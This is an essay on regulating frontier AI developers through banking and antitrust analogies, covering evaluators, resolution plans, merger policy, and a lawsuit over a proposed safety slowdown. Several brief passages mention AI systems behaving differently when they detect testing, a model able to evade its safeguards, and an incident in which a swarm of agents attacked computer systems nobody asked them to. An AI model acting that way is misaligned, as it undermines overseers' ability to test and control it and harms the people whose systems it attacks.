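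Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants, partly because its newest ideas were not yet ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised changes.

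The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. National banks similarly pay fees that fund their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Letting developers choose their evaluators is more dangerous. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter, which moved it from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished its new regulator.

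Evaluators need independence from politicians as well. Officials asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the centre decided which models to block, developers would have a strong reason to lobby the White House.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He objected to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) and said such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

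The evidence from banking supports the first part of this argument. If the rules cost each developer $100 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 20% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million. The second part is weaker, because the plan would exempt companies that are not at or near the frontier. The rules would mainly hurt a newcomer that reaches the frontier before it has many customers. A government could help such a company by paying for its evaluators.

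The proposed wait would mostly burden the leaders. A developer that trains a much stronger model could not use it for research for 60 to 90 days. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public one, so followers who didn't have to wait would have more time to catch up. The rule therefore seems unlikely to be meant to protect the leaders from followers.

A legal limit on the pace of progress could still benefit the leaders, regardless of compliance costs, by restraining the kind of spending contest that Sutton described. Anthropic and OpenAI could then both spend less on research without either falling behind, and their profits would rise. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. A shared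 slowdown would help protect that place, though antitrust law would determine whether developers may agree on one themselves.

Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as self-interest. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But the October draft would have overridden some state laws, so it matters which version Anthropic's lobbyists support.

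A company can also have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. Congress could adopt much of the plan but have the government choose the evaluators and set the thresholds. That would keep most of the safety benefit and remove much of the opportunity for regulatory capture.

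Sacks would instead leave safety to developers, as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports. Developers have some reason to be careful, since they could lose customers and face lawsuits after a disaster. But a company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, which is also one of the reasons governments make banks hold capital. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is more than Anthropic has on hand, and most developers have far less.

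### Could an AI developer be too big to fail?

If Anthropic ran out of money, programmers would lose their coding agents, customer service lines would lose the model that answers them, and software companies would have to replace Claude in their products. Many large companies already use several developers' models and could switch, but rivals might not have enough spare chips to serve so many new customers at once.

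If an AI developer went bankrupt, its service would probably not stop straight away. Customers can't withdraw a model's parameters the way depositors can empty a bank in two days. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell access to Anthropic's Claude. Since serving users costs only a small part of Anthropic's revenue, a buyer could profitably keep the existing models running and drop most of the research. Creditors who had financed data centres would be in much more trouble than users.

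The most likely buyers are those same cloud companies. A sale to one of them could keep the service running but leave fewer independent developers, much as the 2023 bank rescues enlarged JPMorgan Chase and UBS. If suppliers and lenders came to expect the government to arrange such a sale or a bailout, the largest developers would gain a rescue subsidy like the one in banking. The Bank of England is already worried about AI debt.

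A resolution plan for a developer could be fairly simple compared with a bank's. It would need to:

- list the hospitals, banks and public services that depend on each model, and the substitutes they have tested;
- name a company that could run the models, with computing contracts that survive bankruptcy;
- set aside money to keep security and safety staff for several months;
- say who may buy the parameters, and how to secure or destroy unreleased models that are too dangerous to sell.

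The last item has no good equivalent in banking. An administrator normally sells a failed company's assets to the highest bidder, which for an AI developer might be a hostile government or a company with poor security.

A harder case is a developer that is solvent but has a dangerous model. If evaluators found that a widely used model could evade its safeguards, having another company take over the developer would not solve the problem. Somebody would have to switch the model off, and thousands of businesses would lose it on the same day. Officials might delay to avoid that disruption, which is also why they rescue banks. A plan should include a way to move customers back to an older model, and regulators should test this before they need it.

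### Supervising the suppliers of banks

Financial regulators already have some power over technology companies that banks depend on. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine services that outside firms provide to banks, so examiners visit core providers as well as banks. Under British rules in force since January 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. A designated supplier must test its resilience, report serious incidents and plan for disruption.

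The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets up a similar regime. In November 2025 European authorities designated 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months.

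An AI developer could fall under the same kind of rules if enough banks relied on it. Ashurst reports concern within the Bank of England about financial firms' reliance on a few AI providers, including about one-sided contracts and the difficulty of switching providers. Community banks make similar complaints about their core providers.

This body of law offers a practical starting point because it regulates a supplier according to how many others depend on it, regardless of its size or computing budget. But it is meant to keep financial services running. It would require a developer to keep its model available to banks during a power failure, while barely addressing the use of that model to attack a hospital.

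### Risks that don't appear on a balance sheet

Accountants can disagree about what a loan is worth, but they all measure it in money, follow the same rules and have long records of how often borrowers default. A regulator can use these to estimate how much capital a bank needs to survive a recession. No one can yet calculate how much extra testing makes up for a given increase in an AI model's ability to hack.

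Unlike a loan, an AI model may also recognise that it is being examined and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, as one reason why outsiders can't rely on testing a finished model. The paper adds that severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on how the company monitors it. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told CNBC that a major risk might appear only in a combination of conditions that evaluators never tried. The bank stress test that assumed falling interest rates was a milder case of this problem. Evaluators inside the company can study training records and monitoring systems as well as the model's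 answers, so they are more useful than outside testers. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

Bank supervision also depends on supervisors being able to reach the firms that matter. A bank needs a licence and access to the payment system, and it loses both if the authorities close it. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no regulator can recall them, and anyone with enough chips can remove the safeguards. If the United States blocks a dangerous model, a foreign developer may publish a comparable one a few months later. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Rules for a few American developers could give defenders those months to fix software and prepare,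 but holding back a capability for longer would require an agreement with China or controls on chips.

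## Competition policy for a market with a few developers

Supervisors try to make large banks safer, while competition authorities try to stop mergers from leaving customers with too few banks. American authorities reviewed bank mergers throughout the years when the four largest banks' share of deposits tripled.

### Why bank merger rules didn't stop concentration

When two American banks want to merge, regulators look mainly at their shares of deposits in each local market. Under guidelines from 1995, they looked more closely if the merger would raise a market's HHI by more than 200 points to above 1,800. A merger between banks with shares of a% and b% raises the HHI by 2ab. In a market that ended up above 1,800, banks with 8% and 12% could merge without further questions (192 points), while a merger between banks with 10% and 12% would get a closer look (240 points). Banks that failed the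 test could usually go ahead if they sold some branches. Fleet and BankBoston sold about 300 branches to merge in 1999.

But local merger review protected choice within each local market and was never meant to limit a bank's national size. Two large banks can merge without having competed in any city. Suppose one bank has 20% of deposits in each of 50 cities and another has 20% in each of 50 other cities. If they merge, the new bank is twice as large, but the HHI stays the same in all 100 cities. NationsBank, which was strongest in the South, merged with California's BankAmerica in 1998. The new bank held about 8% of the country's deposits, yet regulators made it sell only a small number of branches. This fits Dick's finding that concentration rose across regions while city markets barely changed.

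The Riegle-Neal Act's 10% limit on interstate mergers applies nationally, but it still allows a lot of concentration, since ten banks could hold every deposit in the country without any one exceeding it. It also doesn't apply to purchases of failing banks, or to growth from a bank's own customers. If a bank with 10% of deposits grows by 7% a year while total deposits grow by 5%, it will have more than 13% after 15 years without buying another bank.

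A similar cap would have done little in AI so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI grew by winning customers. It would stop them from buying each other, but it might not cover deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, in which the buyer hired the staff and licensed the technology. If the cap exempted failing companies, it would stop working in the kind of bust Wheeler fears.

### Utility rules, separation and public options

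Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals for AI include regulating developers as utilities, separating companies that control several stages of production, and creating a public option, meaning AI that the government provides.

A utility regulator lets a company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair profit. This makes sense if a single developer will win whatever the government does. It works for water companies because their product and costs change slowly, but AI developers replace their models within months. If several developers could have survived, the regulator would be setting prices for products that competition was about to replace. Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a disaster for AI, because the regulator would also have to decide which improvements were worth paying for, and nobody can predict improvements well. They add that utility rules replace competition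 with a managed monopoly, while most of the other proposals try to increase competition, so it makes little sense to combine them.

Structural separation could mean forbidding cloud companies from owning AI developers. The reason to do so is that cloud companies may favour their own AI over that of the developers who rent from them. If they don't, separation could raise prices. Suppose computing costs $10 and every company adds 50%. An integrated company charges customers $15, while a separate cloud company charges the developer $15 and the developer charges customers $22.50. Separation could also reduce developers' funding if it stopped cloud companies from investing in them, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic.

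The case for a public option assumes that private developers will overcharge or neglect something the public needs. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public option would add much, because engineers and chips are already scarce. Meta reportedly offered some engineers pay packages of $100 million, and a public laboratory would have to compete with those offers. A general-purpose public model would probably be either extremely expensive or no better than the open-weight models that anyone can download for free. Goldstein and Salib do support a state-run project with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue.

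Narechania and Sitaraman also favour cooperative governance, in which a developer's profits go to its users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers are spending all their profits on research, so they could pay users only by cutting research.

### Keeping the market open

Vipra and Korinek propose that regulators first keep the market open to newcomers by watching for predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive rivals out), strategic lobbying and vertical integration. If only one or a few leading developers remain, regulators may need to treat them like utilities, requiring reasonable prices, equal access, and safety and privacy standards. Vipra and Korinek also want the same rules to apply to AI and to people who do the same work, so that a company can't escape discrimination law by letting a model choose whom to hire.

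Their later work considers data sharing, interoperability and closer scrutiny of mergers as ways to stop the market from tipping to one company. If user data matters as little as Goldstein and Salib think, forcing developers to share it would put people's privacy at risk for almost no benefit. Stricter merger review may lead investors to put less money into start-ups that they can't later sell to a large company. Interoperability, which would let customers replace one model with another or take their past conversations with them, is useful even if the market never tips.

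Gahntz looks for policies that would help in most of his four scenarios rather than trying to predict the market. He recommends interoperability, easier switching between cloud companies, government purchases that support alternatives, and conditions on public spending on AI. If he is wrong, these policies would probably do fairly little harm. Easier cloud switching would do little against a dominant developer with its own data centres, and a public hospital that had to buy from a smaller supplier might get a worse model.

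### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now", even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They think the benefits of innovation currently outweigh the waste of several companies doing similar research.

They illustrate their optimism with a scenario for 2045. The world economy has grown by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated 6% of it and each receive about $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each makes a profit of $100 billion, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's is today, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

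Goldstein and Salib present this only as a possibility, and it depends on the 1% margin. At 15%, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026, each company would earn $1.5 trillion.

If Goldstein and Salib are wrong, waiting could make regulation harder, because a dominant developer will have more money to spend on fighting it. Narechania gives this as a reason to act early. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis, so they don't address the concern about cloud companies that sell AI.

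A government can impose price controls later if a monopoly appears, but it can rarely separate two companies once they have combined their staff and systems. There is therefore a good case for waiting to regulate prices, but a weak one for waiting to review mergers.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Authorities are paying more attention to chips, cloud services and distribution than to developers' shares of model sales. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa 2026), a survey for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies while competing with them in data centre chips. The Department of Justice is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. Officials want to know whether the deal would tie Hugging Face's users to CUDA,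 Nvidia's software for its own chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' chips.

The deal shows how a merger can escape review in the European Union. The European Commission normally has to approve a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, though Nvidia is paying about 86 times that amount. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate anyway, but the Commission's power to review such small targets is in dispute. Nvidia challenged the Commission's review of its acquisition of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that was also below the threshold, and an EU court is due to rule in December.

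Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has examined whether merger law covers deals between AI developers and large technology companies. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but allowed it. It found that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic fell outside its merger powers, and in 2025 it found the same for Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In July 2025, its inquiry into cloud services recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

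American enforcement has also become less predictable. In June 2026 Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Gail Slater, the division's former head, still worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through prices or access to computing.

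### Personal agents as gatekeepers

Since mid-2026 all the major AI companies have released personal agents that can shop, book travel and send messages for their users. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few of these agents could become the intermediaries between most people and everyone who sells to them. A company that owned such an agent could charge shops high commissions, steer users towards advertisers, or use personal data to work out the most each person would pay.

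Suppose a shop earns $10 on each $100 sale, and half of its customers start buying through one agent that charges a 6% commission. The shop's profit on each of those sales falls to $4. If it refused to pay, it might lose half its customers. Customers would have no reason to object, because they would never see the commission.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have an advantage in agents that has little to do with training costs. An agent is more useful if it can read its user's email, calendar, documents and messages. Google and Microsoft already run services for all of these, and Meta is strong in messaging and social media. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that can support the companies' agents. A rival with an equally good model would need users to connect each service separately, and might need Google's or Microsoft's permission. The market for agents could therefore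 become concentrated even if models were cheap and interchangeable.

Agents are too new for anyone to know how often people will switch, so this is still a prediction. But authorities have already acted on similar problems. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, although Google may still pay to have it preinstalled on phones. That December the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. Rules that let users move their agent's memory and permissions to a competitor would be easiest to introduce now, before most people have chosen an agent.

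### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Competition policy normally treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as one of the most serious violations. Some AI companies now say they need something close to such an agreement for safety.

In June 2026, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, a possibility that Anthropic had raised. On 12 September, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of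 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued the companies in California. They claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

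The complaint says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

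The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement. Four executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The lawsuit could still discourage useful cooperation, because a company that asks whether a conversation is legal now risks having the question used against it.

A waiver looks unlikely for now. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried earlier in the year to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October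 the companies were seeking much more than permission for certain conversations. They wanted a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### What rivals may discuss

American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The table is a rough guide to how the law would probably treat different kinds of cooperation.

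| What the companies do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each decides by itself to slow down | Very low |
| They jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown | Very low, even if the law would help them |
| They share details of a dangerous failure or a testing method | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| They write a common safety test, and each decides when to release | Moderate, and it depends on the details |
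| They agree to delay models or limit research | High, even if their motive is safety |

The last row follows from a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The subscribers' complaint doesn't allege that the AI companies' fears are fake, and under this ruling it may not need to allege this.

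Antitrust authorities have acted against agreements to slow down technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies were holding back a safer product, whereas AI developers say they would be holding back a dangerous one. A court would have to decide which kind of product an agreement held back, and the companies would have most of the evidence.

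The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. The Chamber published only seven anonymous answers, so this isn't a survey of the profession, but the agreement among experts of different political views is notable.

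A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. Neither stops private plaintiffs from suing, so a letter wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A separate law limits damages to actual losses, rather than triple that amount, for joint research ventures that notify the government. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

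In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding. She adds that a cartel would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which does much to keep companies careful.

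Their objection is convincing for information about failures. In an incident that helped prompt Amodei's essay, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Other developers can learn from this without promising anything about their own release dates. But sharing information doesn't solve the problem of a company that wants to slow down and fears its rivals won't. That requires an agreement or a law, and obeying a law isn't collusion. Even the subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for one.

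An agreement to slow down might not last. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. If three developers slowed down, Meta and the Chinese companies would gain customers by not doing so.

### Would more competitors make AI safer?

The best argument that more competitors mean more danger is that they shorten the leader's head start. Suppose several developers are working on similar models, and each is equally likely to finish on any day of the coming year. With three developers, the first will finish three months before the second on average. With 11, the average gap is one month. A leader that wants two more months of testing can usually finish it before the second developer catches up if there are three developers, but with 11 it will probably lose its lead. Vipra and Korinek accept that concentration may help safety for this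 reason. Banks may behave similarly. In Désiré and Pandolfo's model, more competition leads them to take more risk.

But a monopolist might not use the extra time for safety. If a developer's model helps a stranger commit a crime, most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, whether or not it has competitors. Customers can't leave a careless monopolist for a competitor, and a government would struggle to shut it down. Competitors also check each other's work. Suppose each developer has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw that all their models share. If three developers search independently and tell each other what they find, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 97%. In practice, they use similar methods and would miss some of the same flaws, so the benefit would be smaller.

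The first argument is strongest when nothing obliges rivals to be equally careful. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which is a reason not to let the company set the pace. If the law required every developer to spend two months on testing, no company would lose its place by testing, whether there were three developers or 11. Similarly, governments use capital rules to stop banks from competing by holding too little capital. A national law can't bind foreign developers, but merging the American ones wouldn't slow the foreign ones down either.
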